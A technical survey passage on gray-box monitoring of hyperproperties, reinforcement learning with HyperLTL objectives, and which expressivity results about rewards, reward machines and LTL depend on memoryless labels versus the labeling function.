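A monitor that watches a system run can collect several traces, but only finitely many, and each only up to its current length. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) studies what such a monitor can conclude. If all traces must agree on when $a$ holds, two traces that disagree prove a violation. If each trace only needs to agree with some other trace, the monitor can never detect a violation, because a matching trace may still appear.

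They prove that a formula $\forall\pi\,\exists\pi'.\,\Box F$, where $F$ compares the current labels of the two traces, is non-monitorable if and only if $F$ meets two conditions. Non-monitorable means that no observation can ever settle whether the system satisfies the formula. The first condition is that $F$ is false for some set of labels when both traces have that same set. The second is that for every set of labels on $\pi$, some set on $\pi'$ makes $F$ true.

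Secrecy has this form if the courier must sometimes carry books and sometimes medicine. $F$ then requires the two traces to agree on the position and differ on the parcel. $F$ is false if both traces have the same labels, and for any labels on one trace there are labels on the other that make $F$ true. So a monitor that records both routes and parcels can never reach a verdict if it has no other information about the courier. After a hundred trips with books in the lift and medicine on the stairs, the courier could still carry books on the stairs on the next trip.

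If the monitor is also given that the courier has exactly one route for each parcel, one trip with books in the lift and one with medicine on the stairs are enough to prove a violation. Stucki and colleagues call this gray-box monitoring. The monitor considers only the systems in a given set $\mathcal S$, and gives a verdict if that verdict is correct for every system in $\mathcal S$ that fits its observations.

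How much evidence must come from observations depends on $\mathcal S$. If $\mathcal S$ contains every possible system, the observations must provide all the evidence, which is often impossible. If it contains only the actual system, the verdict is settled before any observation, and a monitor that can work it out is computing the label $h$. Practical cases lie in between. Stucki and colleagues test whether programs that collect data from several sources collect only data they use. Their monitor looks for evidence of a violation while the program runs and uses static analysis to check that evidence against all possible executions. Its verdicts are sound, but it may not reach one.

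### Reinforcement learning for hyperproperties

Two recent systems use HyperLTL formulas as objectives for learning. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) assigns one policy to each trace variable of the formula. In its main example, a firefighting robot and a medical robot move around a grid. For every path of the firefighter, there should be a path of the medic that reaches all the victims, stays within communication range and enters no burning cell before the firefighter has put out the fire.

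HypRL combines the paths sampled from all the policies into one sequence of joint states, which is self-composition with a different policy for each copy. The reward at each step is the formula's robustness score on the sequence so far.

Once there is a single joint trace, each variable stands for one sampled path, so "every" and "some" have no set of paths to range over. The requirement becomes an ordinary LTL condition on the joint trace. For example, "the two robots are always within range" is a trace property of the pair and needs only a memoryless label on the joint state. The quantifiers still affect what each policy may depend on. With $\forall\exists$, the medic's policy may take the firefighter's path into account, which helps coordination but does not let the reward express more about the joint trace.

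The method also does not express Secrecy for a single courier, which requires all three trace variables in the formula to range over that courier's traces. HypRL would assign a different policy to each variable. The third policy could then copy the courier's route with a different parcel, which would satisfy the formula even if the courier never took that route with that parcel.

The robustness rewards worked well in the experiments, though not uniformly. On four grid maps, two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. The table gives average steps after 1,000 training episodes, with average collisions in brackets. All three methods use the same learning algorithm. The shield is a separate safety mechanism that blocks unsafe actions.

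| Map | Plain rewards | With a shield | HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 (0.19) | 17.4 (0) | 7.6 (0.25) |
| Pentagon | 36.5 (0.28) | 75.2 (0) | 11.9 (0.53) |
| SUNY | 12.0 (0.01) | 11.5 (0) | 12.5 (0) |
| MIT | 41.3 (0.2) | 33.5 (0) | 23.2 (0) |

HypRL was much faster on three of the maps. But on two of them it had more collisions on average than plain rewards, although its formula forbids collisions. These averages are uncertain, with a standard error of 0.5 for HypRL on Pentagon. Only the shield prevented collisions on every map. In the rescue task on a $3 \times 3$ grid, the medic needed about 144 steps to save the victims with HypRL and 787 with hand-designed rewards.

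Some of the advantage probably comes from how the labels are turned into numbers. For the condition "the agent is at its goal", the robustness score is 1 minus the agent's distance from the goal, so the agent gets feedback on every move. A yes/no label would change only when the agent arrived. The designer has to supply the functions and thresholds for each label.

*HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that must act on their own partial observations of the environment. A policy for an existential variable should depend on the other agents' paths, which are available only during training, so the system trains a neural network to predict those paths from the agent's own history. The optimality guarantee assumes that the predictions are accurate.

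One of their examples illustrates that a matching trace can exist without the agent producing it. A firefighter robot and a medic robot each have two possible runs, and they should stay close together until the firefighter reaches a certain cell. The formula with $\forall\exists$ scores 1, because one of the medic's runs fits both of the firefighter's. With $\forall\forall$ the score is 0.75, because one of the four pairings fails. If the robots chose their runs independently and at random, the team would fail a quarter of the time despite the $\forall\exists$ score of 1. That score describes the team's behaviour only if the medic chooses the right run.

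In combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, the version with formulas generally matched or beat the same learning algorithms with standard rewards. On one of the hardest maps, its median win rate reached about 60%, compared with less than 5% for the standard version. Formulas with $\forall\exists$ often did better than the same formulas with $\forall\forall$, and in a firefighting task one algorithm converged after 500,000 training steps instead of 800,000.

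A win rate measures success in the game, though, not how often the agents satisfy the formula. The formulas also contain tactical advice. On the hard map, the formula, unlike the standard rewards, encouraged agents to hold a narrow passage and attack from there. Removing the part of another formula that encouraged agents to shoot at enemies reduced the win rate to almost zero.

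## Which published comparisons depend on the choice of labels?

Several papers have proved that rewards or logics cannot express certain requirements, and some of these results hold only because labels have no memory. We can find out which by allowing finite-state labels, then any labels that depend only on the past, and checking whether each proof still works.

All the papers start from memoryless labels. Alur and colleagues attach them to states, Subramani and colleagues attach them to transitions, and Abel and colleagues use the state description instead of separate labels. Only Alur and colleagues assume that the designer does not know the transition probabilities.

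### Tasks that need one bit of memory

Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories with a fixed number of steps. They consider only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. For each kind, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses.

Suppose the courier moves between two junctions, east and west. At each junction it can turn left or right, and either way it arrives at the other junction. It is equally likely to start at either. The task is to turn the same way at both junctions. Write LR for the policy that turns left at the east junction and right at the west junction, and so on. At every step the robot is at each junction with probability one half, whatever it does, so the value of the policy that does $i$ in the east and $j$ in the west is

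$$V(ij) = \frac{R_E(i) + R_W(j)}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

It follows that

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL),$$

because each side contains all four rewards once. If LL and RR were both better than LR and RL, the left side would be larger. No Markov reward therefore expresses the task, whatever the discount factor. The same equation rules out the opposite task, in which the robot must turn a different way at each junction.

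Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies may have different values as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Some tasks meet only this standard. Suppose every policy except RR is acceptable. If the three acceptable policies had equal values, the equation would give RR the same value. But a reward of 1 for each left turn, with $\gamma = 0.9$, gives LL a value of 10, LR and RL a value of 5, and RR a value of 0. "Turn the same way" fails even the weaker standard, because under the equation the two acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than the two unacceptable ones.

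One bit of memory removes the obstacle. Suppose a label records whether the last turn was to the left, and the robot earns 1 whenever it repeats its last turn. With $\gamma = 0.9$, LL and RR have a value of 9, and LR and RL have a value of 0. The equation no longer applies, because the reward for turning left in the west depends on what the robot did in the east. For the opposite task, Subramani and colleagues use a reward machine that also remembers the last action, and conclude that reward machines can express rankings that Markov rewards cannot. They also give an LTL formula, which requires the second action to differ from the first. It needs no extra label, because the "next" operator connects the two steps.

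Whether a reward can express an ordering of trajectories also depends on the labels. With one state, two actions $a$ and $b$, and trajectories of two steps, the return of $xy$ is $r(x) + \gamma r(y)$. The returns of $aa$ and $bb$ therefore have the same sum as those of $ab$ and $ba$, so no Markov reward can rank both $aa$ and $bb$ above both $ab$ and $ba$. If the reward may depend on the history, the designer can rank the finitely many trajectories in any order by giving the whole reward at the last step, so finite-state labels are enough to express every such ordering.

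The effect of memory on which policy orderings are expressible depends on the environment. Suppose the robot almost surely visits every state under every policy. A reward machine can record the first action taken in each state until it has identified the policy $\pi$, then give a single reward $c_\pi$. If it gives this reward at step $\tau$, the expected return is $c_\pi\,\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]$. A designer who knows the environment can choose $c_\pi$ to give each policy any value, so every ordering of the deterministic policies becomes expressible.

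Memory does not help if no single trace shows enough of the policy. Suppose a random event sends the courier to one of the two junctions with equal probability, and every turn at a junction leads back to that junction. Each trace then contains the robot's choice at only one of them. By the same linearity argument that ruled out a reward for Secrecy, the equation holds again, even if rewards depend on the whole trace. The theorem of Abel and colleagues about policies therefore still holds with richer labels, although its simplest example no longer works. Their other example, in which two policies differ only in a state that the robot never reaches, still works unless a label may depend on the policy itself.

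They also measured how common inexpressible tasks are. The value of a policy is linear in the rewards, so finding a suitable reward means solving a system of linear equations and inequalities, which their algorithm does in polynomial time. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, by default in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They take this as evidence that such tasks are not just contrived corner cases. But the experiment measures what rewards can express without memory, and a reward machine could express all the sets in any of these environments where every policy visits every state.

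### Discounting and reachability

Alur and colleagues prove that even reachability, the simple requirement that a label hold at least once, cannot be translated into a discounted reward machine with the right optimal policies for all transition probabilities.

Suppose the courier has to reach an office and can take the stairs or wait for the lift. On the stairs it arrives in one step with probability $p$, and otherwise it falls and stays there forever. The lift comes with probability $q$ at each later step. If $q > 0$, waiting for the lift succeeds with probability 1, so it is the better choice whenever $p < 1$. The courier earns 1 on arrival. With $p = 0.9$, taking the stairs has a value of 0.9. The table shows the value of waiting for the lift.

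| Discount factor | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.001$ | $q = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

The reward favours the lift only where the value exceeds 0.9. A larger discount factor helps, but with any factor, a slow enough lift will still make the robot take the stairs.

Other rewards fail for the same reason. If $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, the stairs always succeed and the lift never comes, so the stairs must have the higher expected return, by some margin $\varepsilon$. For a large enough $t$, the rewards after step $t$ can add at most $\varepsilon/2$. Now let $q$ be positive but so small that the lift almost certainly doesn't come within $t$ steps, and let $p$ be very slightly less than 1. These changes are too small to close the gap, so the stairs still have the higher expected return, although only the lift now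 guarantees success.

The proof does not rely on a reward machine having finitely many states. Alur and colleagues point out that it covers any reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the history, so no past-only label helps if it has to work for all transition probabilities. The bound on the rewards matters, though, because a reward of $\gamma^{-t}$ for arriving at step $t$ would cancel the discount and make the return 1 on every successful trace. A reward based on finitely many labels cannot do this, because it takes only finitely many values. The theorem is about requirements without a deadline. If the robot must arrive within 100 steps, a reward machine can count the steps and give the right reward, which would be at most about 34,000 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

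Subramani and colleagues find a related difference when the environment is known. Suppose that at each step the courier leaves the dock for good with probability $\alpha$. The formula $\Box d$ has probability 1 if $\alpha = 0$ and probability 0 otherwise, so it ranks staying above all the other policies and ranks those equally. A discounted reward cannot produce this ranking. A small change in $\alpha$ has little effect on the first $n$ steps, and discounting makes later steps contribute little, so the return is a continuous function of $\alpha$. So if all policies with $\alpha > 0$ have the same return, the policy with $\alpha = 0$ must have that return too. The argument works for any past-only labels.

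This matters less if the designer only needs the best policy, since a reward of 1 for each docked step makes staying docked optimal. Alur and colleagues report more generally that, for each environment and LTL formula, some translation to discounted rewards preserves the optimal policies if the discount factor is close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know them cannot tell whether a given factor is large enough.

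The same discontinuity makes LTL objectives sensitive to small errors in a model. Suppose the courier must never leave a safe area. If it waits, it slips out of the area with probability $\delta$ at each step. If it drives through a door instead, it reaches a permanently safe place with probability $\delta$ and otherwise leaves the area. When $\delta = 0$, waiting always succeeds and driving always fails. When $\delta$ is one in a million, waiting eventually fails with probability 1, so driving is better. Alur and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a tiny error in the probabilities can lead to a policy that never succeeds, whereas discounted rewards don't have this problem. They also prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal policies for all safety requirements after a number of mistakes that does not depend on the transition probabilities. These proofs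 use an ordinary memoryless label, and better labels would not change which policies are safe.

### Averages and "infinitely often"

Limit-average rewards avoid the problem with reachability, because a delay before reaching the goal doesn't change the long-run average. Alur and colleagues use a machine with two internal states that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot has reached its goal. The average is 1 on traces that reach the goal and 0 on all others.

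Without memory, a limit average is unaffected by anything that happens only at the start. In an example from Subramani and colleagues, a robot can take either of two routes to the same place, where it then stays forever. LTL and discounted rewards can express a preference for one route, but both routes have the same limit average. One bit of memory removes this limitation. If a label records that the robot took the first route, rewarding that label gives the first route an average of 1 and the other an average of 0.

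Infinite repetition is harder. Alur and colleagues prove that no limit-average reward machine that reads only the label $d$ has the right optimal policies for $\Box\Diamond d$ in every environment. Such a machine has finitely many loops. A loop on which $d$ always holds must have a higher average reward than a loop on which $d$ never holds, since an environment could offer the robot a choice between them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest such difference in average reward. Now consider a trace on which $d$ holds only once every $m$ steps. If $m$ is large, the machine spends nearly all its time in a loop without $d$, so the trace's average reward is less than $\varepsilon/2$ above that loop's. Suppose the robot can choose between this trace and a gamble in which $d$ always holds with probability $p$ and never holds with probability $1-p$. For $p$ slightly below 1, the gamble has the higher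 expected reward, but only the trace satisfies $\Box\Diamond d$ with certainty.

A label computed with a counter helps, whereas finite-state labels computed from $d$ alone don't, because the machine could compute them itself. Let $p$ hold at step $t$ if the robot has docked within the last $\sqrt t$ steps, and let the robot earn 1 whenever $p$ holds. If it docks only finitely often, $p$ eventually fails for good and the average reward is 0. So a policy's average is never higher than its probability of satisfying $\Box\Diamond d$. Some policy with the highest probability depends only on the current state. If the robot keeps docking under this policy, gaps longer than $\sqrt t$ almost surely stop occurring, because the probability of a gap falls exponentially with its length. The policy's average then equals its probability of satisfying $\Box\Diamond d$, so every policy with the best average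 also has the best probability. The same label works in every finite environment.

### An open problem and its answer

Alur and colleagues left open whether limit-average reward machines can replace LTL formulas if the designer may build a different machine for each set of states, actions and labels, still without knowing the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) showed that they can, for all omega-regular requirements.

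A simple machine shows why this is possible. It runs a deterministic parity automaton for the formula alongside the environment. A position is a pair of an environment state and an automaton state. The machine records every transition between positions so far and the action the robot took at each position. If the robot ever takes two different actions at the same position, the reward is 0 from then on. Otherwise, the reward is 1 whenever the highest priority among the positions reachable from the current one through recorded transitions is even.

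If the robot always takes the same action at each position, it almost surely ends up circulating in a set of positions and eventually sees every transition that can occur there. From then on, the reward is always 1 if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. A policy's average is therefore at most its probability of satisfying the formula. By a standard result about finite MDPs, some deterministic policy that depends only on the position maximises this probability, and its average equals that probability. So any policy with the best average also has the best probability.

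The machine has to read actions as well as states. The definitions of Toro Icarte and colleagues and of Subramani and colleagues allow this, while the machines of Alur and colleagues change state based only on the environment's states. But Alur and colleagues also asked whether one can enlarge the environment, without knowing its probabilities, so that a reward on the new states has the right optimal policies. Adding the machine's memory to the environment's state does this, because their definition lets the enlarged state depend on the action.

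The machine also changes the comparison by Subramani and colleagues, who consider only policies that depend only on the current state. With memoryless labels, they found that limit-average rewards and LTL could each express rankings that the other could not. For such policies, we can drop the rule about taking two different actions, and the average reward equals the probability that the formula holds even if the policy chooses its actions at random. With finite-state labels, limit-average rewards can therefore produce every ranking that LTL can. The converse fails because LTL cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment.

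With past-only labels that have unlimited memory, limit averages can also reproduce discounted returns. If the rewards are scaled so that the return lies between 0 and 1, and a label holds whenever the share of earlier steps with that label is below the discounted sum so far, then that share tends to the return. So with such labels, limit-average rewards can produce every ranking of these policies that LTL, Markov rewards or reward machines can.

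This is not so clear for policies that depend on the history. Subramani and colleagues note that all their negative results carry over to such policies, but some of their positive ones do not. The machine above also preserves only which of these policies are best, not their whole ranking.

### Verdicts, expected values and single scores

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms and settle all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism with itself. Some of the differences they find don't depend on what labels record. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for three different actions strictly order the three policies that each always take one of those actions, under both discounting and averaging. An LTL formula has only two verdicts, so it must tie at least two of these policies.

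Applying a function after taking the expected value can also express a requirement that applying one beforehand cannot. Subramani and colleagues use a function that is 1 when the expected return is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This expresses "probability at least one half", which, by the linearity argument, no function of single traces can express.

A third kind of ranking has no numerical score. Suppose the designer cares first about the probability $x$ that the courier delivers its parcel, and breaks ties by the probability $y$ that it returns to the dock. If a score $J(x,y)$ expressed this ranking, the intervals from $J(x,0)$ to $J(x,1)$ would not overlap for different values of $x$. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, but there are uncountably many values of $x$ and only countably many rational numbers, so no such score exists. Subramani and colleagues use such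 rankings to show that some objectives cannot be represented by any real-valued function of policies. Labels only help to compute a score, so no choice of labels can remove this limit.

They also discuss whether these rankings are reasonable. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a ranking of probability distributions over finitely many outcomes comes from an expected value exactly if it is complete and transitive and satisfies continuity and independence. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. If only finitely many traces are possible, any ranking that no function of traces can produce must violate continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues therefore ask whether going beyond functions of traces gains much.

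A designer who cares about secrecy has a good reason to reject independence here. If the two couriers that take the lift with only one kind of parcel are equally bad, independence implies that tossing a coin to choose between them is equally bad too, even though the coin toss keeps the secret from an onlooker who doesn't see the result.

### A wrapper that can read the whole trace

Subramani and colleagues also prove that some formalisms are equally expressive, and one of these results depends on something very like an unrestricted label. They consider rewards with a wrapper, a function $f$ applied to the return of each trace before taking the expected value:

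$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E\big[f(G(\xi))\big].$$

They show that such rewards can produce every ranking that any function from traces to real numbers can.

The proof chooses rewards and a discount factor so that no two traces have the same return. For example, if there are ten possible transitions, their rewards can be the numbers 0 to 9, with $\gamma = 0.01$. A trace that starts with transitions 3, 7 and 1 then has a return that begins 3.0701. The wrapper can decode the whole trace from the return and assign it any value, such as 1 if the trace meets Frequency and 0 otherwise. The Markov reward contributes only the code, just as the formula $f$ contributed nothing when its label already contained the verdict.

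Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on arbitrarily complex functions and infinite precision. They consider it futile to look for definitions that nobody can exploit, and instead suggest repeating the comparison under restrictions. They list three kinds of restriction, all of which would have a large effect.

- One is to limit the precision of the numbers that the wrapper receives. An ordinary computer number has about 16 significant digits, so in the example the wrapper could read only about the first eight steps.
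- Another is to require the wrapper to be continuous, differentiable, monotonic, analytic or computable. The discounted return is a continuous function of the trace, so a continuous wrapper cannot give 1 to traces that meet Finiteness and 0 to the others. Computability has much the same effect, because a program can read only finitely many digits before it has to commit to an approximate answer. A monotonic wrapper may still jump, so it can express a threshold on the return.
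- The last is to limit the number of reward functions. Two of their other equivalences need one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which for 20 rooms and four actions means 1,600.

The list omits labels because the comparison has already fixed them as transitions. But restricting the labels does not keep a comparison meaningful if another part of the specification can be an arbitrary function of the trace.

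### Modal tasks

According to Subramani and colleagues, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that some tasks of each kind named in the title cannot be expressed by a Markov reward. A modal task concerns what could happen as well as what does happen. For example, the courier must always be able to return to the dock, whether or not it ever does.

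Two buildings can have the same rooms but differ in the storeroom door, which locks behind the robot in the first building and stays open in the second. If the robot enters the storeroom and stays there forever, its trace can be the same in both buildings, but the robot violates the requirement only in the first. No label that depends only on the trace can therefore express the requirement in both.

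The task is easy to specify for a single known building. The designer can work out from which rooms the robot can reach the dock, label those rooms, and either require that the label always hold or give a penalty when it does not. The label is memoryless, but the rule that defines it depends on the transition function. Unlike a label for what an onlooker knows, it does not depend on the policy, so it remains correct while the robot learns, but it becomes incorrect if someone changes the lock. Whether modal tasks are expressible therefore depends on whether the designer may choose labels after learning which transitions are possible.

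### The results sorted by what they depend on

The table shows how giving labels memory affects each result. Labels here may depend on the states and actions of a single trace, but not on the transition probabilities or the policy.

| Result | What it depends on | Finite-state labels | Any past-only labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Markov reward for "same turn at both junctions" (Abel and colleagues) | memory | disappears | disappears |
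| No Markov reward for some orderings of trajectories (Abel and colleagues) | memory | disappears | disappears |
| Limit averages ignore which route the robot took (Subramani and colleagues) | memory | disappears | disappears |
| No limit-average machine over $d$ alone for $\Box\Diamond d$ (Alur and colleagues) | memory | remains if labels depend only on $d$ | disappears |
| A stack makes reward machines more expressive (Varricchione and colleagues) | memory | remains | disappears |
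| No discounted translation of reachability (Alur and colleagues) | discounting | remains | remains |
| No discounted reward ranks staying above all other policies and ties the rest (Subramani and colleagues) | discounting | remains | remains |
| LTL cannot put three policies in order (Subramani and colleagues) | two-valued verdicts | remains | remains |
| No function of traces for "probability at least one half" (Subramani and colleagues) | averaging over traces | remains | remains |
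| Rankings that use one goal only to break ties (Subramani and colleagues) | a single numerical score | remains | remains |
| Modal tasks in several environments (Skalse and Abate) | the dynamics | remains | remains |

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* ranks reward machines below LTL, and the distinction also shows why this is wrong. If the machines use discounted returns, neither formalism is below the other, because each can express a ranking that the other can't. LTL can rank staying at the dock above everything else, and reward machines can put three policies in order. Past-only labels don't change this, because discounting causes the first difference and LTL's two-valued verdicts cause the second. If the machines use limit averages and policies depend only on the current state, reward machines can produce every ranking that LTL can, and more, so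 the paper's order is reversed.

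## How can one tell whether the labels carry the requirement?

Suppose someone trains a classifier to watch the courier through the building's cameras and report at each step whether the courier has done its job properly so far. A program computes this label from a single trace, using only what the cameras have recorded up to that step. The label meets every restriction discussed so far, yet $\Box p$ over it expresses as little of the requirement as the one-letter formula does for Frequency. Limits on a label's inputs therefore don't prevent the label from containing the whole requirement. To find out whether it does, one has to measure how much of the requirement is in the formula and how much is in the labeling function.

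### Counting requirements on a fixed horizon

Suppose the courier starts at the dock, is either at the dock or in the corridor at each of the next three steps, and then stays docked for good. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible traces. A requirement is a set of traces, so there are $2^8 = 256$ requirements, and LTL can express all of them with $d$ as the only label. For example,

$$\bigcirc d \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc\neg d \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc d$$

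is true on exactly one trace, and a disjunction of such formulas can pick out any set of traces. Automata and reward machines can express all 256 requirements too. The same is true for any fixed horizon if the labels distinguish the positions, so extra labels cannot add expressive power. They can only make formulas shorter.

Most requirements have no short formula. With 20 free steps instead of three, there are 1,048,576 traces and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ requirements. If formulas are built from 16 different symbols, fewer than one requirement in ten has a formula shorter than 262,144 symbols, because there are too few shorter formulas to cover more. The same counting argument applies to automata and any other notation. On a fixed horizon, formalisms therefore differ only in which requirements they describe briefly.

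Such a difference arises with Parity. Suppose the courier moves freely up to an even step $N$ and stays docked afterwards. By Wolper's induction, a formula over $d$ with fewer than $N-1$ "next" operators has the same truth value whether the courier's only absence is at step $N-1$ or at step $N$. Only the absence at step $N$ violates Parity, so a formula over $d$ that expresses Parity needs at least $N-1$ "next" operators. An automaton needs three states for every $N$.

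### The size of the formula and the size of the labeling function

A better label shortens the formula but lengthens the labeling function. The table compares the lengths of three ways to express Parity for $N = 100$, not counting brackets.

| Labels | States needed to compute the labels | Formula | Symbols in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | one | $d \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc(d \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc(d \wedge \dots))$ | 201 |
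| $d$, and $q$ for the even steps | two | $\Box(q \to d)$ | 4 |
| $r$: docked at every even step so far | three | $\Box r$ | 2 |

With $r$, the labeling function does everything except require that there never be a violation. A fair measure of size therefore adds both parts,

$$\ell(\varphi) + \ell(L),$$

where $\ell(\varphi)$ is the length of the formula and $\ell(L)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the labels. No general method can find the shortest program, so in practice $\ell(L)$ is the length of the best program anyone has written. If $\ell(\varphi)$ is a few symbols and $\ell(L)$ is about as long as a program that checks the requirement directly, the labels carry the requirement.

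Counting only a machine's states can be misleading. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses reward machines whose transitions may carry conditions such as "all yellow checkpoints". In one task, an agent must visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal. An ordinary reward machine has to keep track of which yellow checkpoints the agent has visited, and with ten of them there are 1,024 possibilities. The new machine needs a single transition for this step, but it also has a buffer that stores everything the agent has observed since the machine entered its current state. The record of visited checkpoints is therefore in the buffer instead of the states.

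Many papers give no size for the labeling function at all. According to *Do It for HER*, most work on logical rewards and reward machines treats it as a black box, which makes errors likely, makes it harder to generalise between tasks and undermines the interpretability of the formulas. The paper instead moves the content of the labels into the formula. For a warehouse robot that must pick up a certain light object, the condition is

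$$(x-x_o)^2 + (y-y_o)^2 < r^2 \;\wedge\; i = \text{H123} \;\wedge\; w < 10,$$

where $(x,y)$ is the robot's position, $(x_o,y_o)$ the object's, $i$ its identifier and $w$ its weight. An off-the-shelf solver evaluates the condition, so nobody has to write a separate program for the label "at the object", and anyone who reads the formula can see what the label means. This works only for conditions that a solver can handle. "The parcel looks damaged" would still need a classifier.

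### How many examples does each part need?

A label that can be any function of the trace is impossible to learn from a sample. With 20 free steps, a learner who has seen the correct verdict on 1,000 different traces has no information about the other 1,047,576, because every combination of verdicts on them is still possible. To learn the label $d$, the learner needs one example of each position.

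Suppose the learner has $d$ and looks for a three-state automaton that accepts the right traces. There are 5,832 candidates, since there are 729 possible sets of transitions and eight possible sets of accepting states. By a standard bound in learning theory, a candidate that correctly classifies 234 random traces has, with a probability of at least 95%, an error rate of at most 5% on new traces from the same source. How useful this is depends on the source. If the courier picks each position by tossing a coin, it meets Parity over 20 steps only once in 1,024 traces on average, so an automaton that rejects everything is nearly always right.

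The experiments in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* have the same problem. In a grid with coloured triangles and circles, a random policy produced trajectories, and a hand-written function recorded at each step which of five labels held: red, green, blue, triangle and circle. One method trained a classifier for the labels and let a reward machine combine them. A comparison method, whose designers knew the tasks in advance, used the same data to train a network to predict the tasks' rewards directly. The paper also tests both methods on a simulated robot arm. In each case, an agent learned from the predicted rewards, and the table gives its average return according to the true labels.

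| Task | Average return in the data | Learned labels and a reward machine | Learned task rewards | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, green and blue triangle in order | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| the same, as often as possible | 0.04 | 5.36 | 0 | 5.36 |
| all six objects, with constraints on the order of colours | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| red, blue and green object in order, avoiding triangles | −0.84 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 1 |
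| robot arm: hold up the red box as long as possible | 41.7 | 1,538 | 0 | 1,538 |

This is probably because the data contained few successful attempts at the tasks but many examples of each label. In the grid, the network that predicted rewards directly gave almost every trajectory a reward near zero. On the robot arm, agents needed extra rewards for progress towards each label as well as correct labels. Without those rewards, the method with learned labels scored zero too.

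A smaller machine can also be easier to learn even if the total memory stays the same. The standard learner that Ardon and colleagues describe chooses among candidate transition rules, and their number grows with the square of the number of machine states. With ten labels and up to two alternatives per transition, six states give 800 candidate rules and four states give 240.

### Reusing labels for new requirements

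A label that means "this trace meets Parity" is useless for Finiteness, whereas $d$ serves for both. If the same labels serve $m$ requirements, the total size is

$$\ell(L) + \ell(\varphi_1) + \dots + \ell(\varphi_m),$$

so the cost of the labels counts only once. With a made-to-measure label for each requirement, every new requirement needs a new labeling function. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* gives an idea of the possible savings. Five labels have $2^{2^5}$, or about 4.3 billion, logically different combinations, even without temporal operators. To estimate how close the agent is to satisfying any of them, the method learns only ten functions, one for each label and one for its negation, at the price of some approximation error.

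A designer can test reuse by fixing the labels, having someone else write new requirements, and checking how many of them have short formulas over those labels. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with learned labels. An agent saw images of a grid and received one of 10,000 LTL formulas as its task, without being told what the labels in the formulas meant. It received only a reward of 1 when a trace was certain to satisfy the formula, −1 when it was certain to violate it, and 0 otherwise. A single network learned to label images for all the formulas. On new, longer formulas that also required the agent to avoid something throughout, the agent's average return was 0.77, against 0.75 for an agent with the true labels and −0.02 for an earlier method that also learned without them.

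In a second environment, the learned labels were more than 95% accurate, but the agents failed on tasks that required avoiding something. Agents with the true labels failed too, so labeling errors were not the cause. The test is also limited because the new formulas used the same labels as the old ones, and each label described only where the agent was.

### Why many tasks reveal what the labels mean

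Rewards for whole tasks can teach a network what the labels mean because most wrong interpretations eventually lead to a wrong reward. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) counts the wrong interpretations that never do. It considers every way of replacing each label with a label from the same set, which gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ replacements for five labels. A replacement that changes at least one label is a reasoning shortcut if the specification still gives the same output on every label sequence.

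In one example, a grid contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. Exactly one of five labels holds at each step, one for each of these and one for "empty". The task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. Permuting these three labels preserves the task, and so does replacing "gem" and "empty" each with either of the two, so $6 \times 4 = 24$ replacements preserve it, including the identity. The next table compares this task with others.

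| Specification over five labels | Replacements that preserve it |
|---|---|
| $\Diamond\,\text{done}$ | 256 |
| visit pickaxe, lava and door in any order | 24 |
| the same, and a separate task: pickaxe before door | 4 |

If the task is only $\Diamond\,\text{done}$, the other four labels are interchangeable, and any network that detects success will do. With the two tasks in the last row, only the gem and the empty cell remain interchangeable, and neither task mentions them. The number of surviving replacements therefore measures how much the formula contributes, and it is large when the formula has little structure and the labels carry the requirement. In their experiments, Umili and colleagues found an average of 27 replacements for tasks that only involve visiting places, and 6 when the agent also had to avoid something.

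### Recovering a machine and its labels together

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* gives conditions under which one can work out which part of the requirement the reward machine encodes and which part the labeling function encodes, even when both are unknown. The learner has the environment's transition probabilities, an upper bound $u$ on the number of machine states, and the probabilities with which an expert picks its actions after each history of states up to some length. If the expert acts differently after two histories that end in the same environment state, those histories must lead to different machine states, as is also true when the labels are known. A solver searches for every combination of machine and labels that fits all such pairs.

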